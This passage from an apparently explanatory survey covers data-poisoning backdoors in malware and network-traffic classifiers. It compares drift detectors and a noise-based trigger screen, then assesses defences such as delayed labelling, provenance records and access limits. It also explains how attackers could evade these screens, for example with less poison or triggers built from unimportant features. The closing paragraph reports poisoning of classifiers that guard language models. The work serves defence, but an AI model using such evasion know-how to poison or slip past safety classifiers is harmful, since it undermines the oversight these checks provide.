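More poison usually helps an attacker against an ordinary classifier, but here it could lower the success rate with either drift detector. The researchers' explanation is that the compression network must also be able to rebuild each file from the few numbers that represent it. As poisoned files increased, the space near the benign centre became too crowded to keep them apart, so training pushed files with the trigger outwards, and malware with the trigger then looked like drift. The effect was strongest on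 the Android data, which have far more features.

CADE and Transcendent responded differently when the attacker altered malware without poisoning any data. A very large alteration moved the file deep into the benign side and far from both class centres. CADE treated it as drift because of its distance from the centres, so the attack succeeded less often. Transcendent could treat it as typical because it was far from the boundary. Switching from CADE to Transcendent could therefore reduce protection against larger alterations.

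None of this defends against an attacker who knows about it, because that attacker can use less poison. The experiment also assumed that many analysts were available. They reviewed 8% of the Windows files, and at that rate a scanner with a million new files a day would send them 80,000. To isolate the effect of poisoning, the researchers added only poisoned files when they retrained, but a real update would contain many others.

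### Screening files by adding noise

In 2024, Yudin and colleagues designed a screen to separate files with a trigger from files that are merely new. It assumes that the current model already has a backdoor. The screen replaces some of a file's most important features with values from a random file of the opposite class and runs the model again, repeating this many times with more and more features. It measures how much the model's average malware score changes. If the replacement values destroy the trigger, the score of a triggered malicious file should change a lot, while an ordinary file's score should be more stable.

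They first tested this on a neural network that recognises botnet traffic. In each test, they left one application out of the training data so that it would be new to the network, and poisoned 5% of the benign training samples. When Gmail was the new application and the screen replaced 100 features, scores changed by about 225% for triggered traffic, about 150% for Gmail traffic, and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic.

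Across all the poisoned models, the best cut-off was a change of 140% to 160%. The average Gmail sample was right at that cut-off, so the screen would probably have rejected a large share of the Gmail traffic. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to let new applications through. When the botnet family Tinba was the new class, its traffic looked like familiar traffic and was easy to tell from the poison.

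Other tools did worse. DUBIOUS, an earlier screen by two of the same researchers, caught 96% of the triggered traffic but was wrong on 32% of all samples, mostly because it rejected clean ones. With Gmail as the new application, its error rate rose to 72%. On Android apps, CADE could not separate triggered apps from new malware, while the noise test produced the largest change for triggered apps and the second largest for new malware. The noise test on Android used 10,000 random replacements per app at each noise level, which would take a lot of compute on a large feed.

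The screen detects a trigger only if the model has already learned it. If the current model is clean, the first poisoned files have no hidden effect for the noise to destroy, so they would probably pass as ordinary new software and plant the backdoor at the next retraining. All the attacks used trigger strategies from the explanation-guided attack by Severi and colleagues. An attacker who knew about the screen could build the trigger from less important features, which the noise does not alter.

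### Controls with some measurements behind them

Partial evidence supports waiting before using new files. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before the second scan for EMBER2024, and the results on greyware show that more than half of the doubtful labels can change on a later scan. A delay also gives analysts time to notice a surge like the one in 2020. It probably wouldn't correct a spoofed label, because the scanners would still recognise the inserted file. Waiting also means the detector learns nothing from the newest malware for three months, and a spam filter could hardly wait that long.

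There is also some evidence for using a protected test set. Nelson and colleagues used one in reject on negative impact, a defense that caught every dictionary attack but missed focused attacks. The TikTok experiment shows the same limit. At a false positive rate of 1%, five variants lowered the boosted trees' detection of malware only from 96.6% to 96.5%, but the detector flagged TikTok in every run. A protected test set would reveal this only if it contained TikTok.

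Running the old and new classifiers side by side on live traffic would do better, since that traffic would include TikTok, whose verdict would change. But this comparison can't reveal a backdoor before the attacker starts to use it, because live traffic doesn't contain the trigger until then.

### Controls that are still recommendations

Using several label sources is sensible if they work differently. Thirteen scanners flagged the spoofed apps, but all because of the same inserted file, so their agreement added little evidence beyond a single scanner's result. Running the apps in a sandbox would give a more independent check, because the spoofed apps did nothing harmful. Lan and colleagues did not test this, and a sandbox also misses malware that stays inactive under observation.

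Records of where each file came from, who submitted it and which scanners determined its label would help an owner recover from an attack, though not prevent one. After discovering the attack, the owner could remove everything from the same source and retrain. In the 2020 incident, for example, an owner with good records could have searched for every file with the shared compile time.

Bursztein recommends telling outsiders as little as possible about the classifier's decisions, withholding confidence scores in particular, and limiting how often they can test it. He meant this to protect against evasion, but it would also hinder RAMP, which needs up to 1,000 scored queries for each poisoned program. It would not affect an attacker who has built a good substitute model.

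Restricting access to the training data is meant to stop insiders. MITRE's catalogue describes the case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company whose badly configured code repository let an outside researcher register an account in 2020 and find production credentials. MITRE notes that anyone with access to the training data could make such a system misclassify whatever they chose, and advises minimal access rights, multi-factor authentication, and monitoring. Neither MITRE nor Bursztein gives figures for how well these measures work against poisoning. NIST's caution about empirical defences also applies to these measures.

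Classifiers that guard language models face the same two kinds of attacker. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders who could influence only the harmful examples could still cause both false alarms and missed attacks by poisoning about 1% of the training data. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that an attack needed only a small, roughly constant number of poisoned examples, regardless of the training set's size. They suggest that companies restrict which of their own staff can reach the data.
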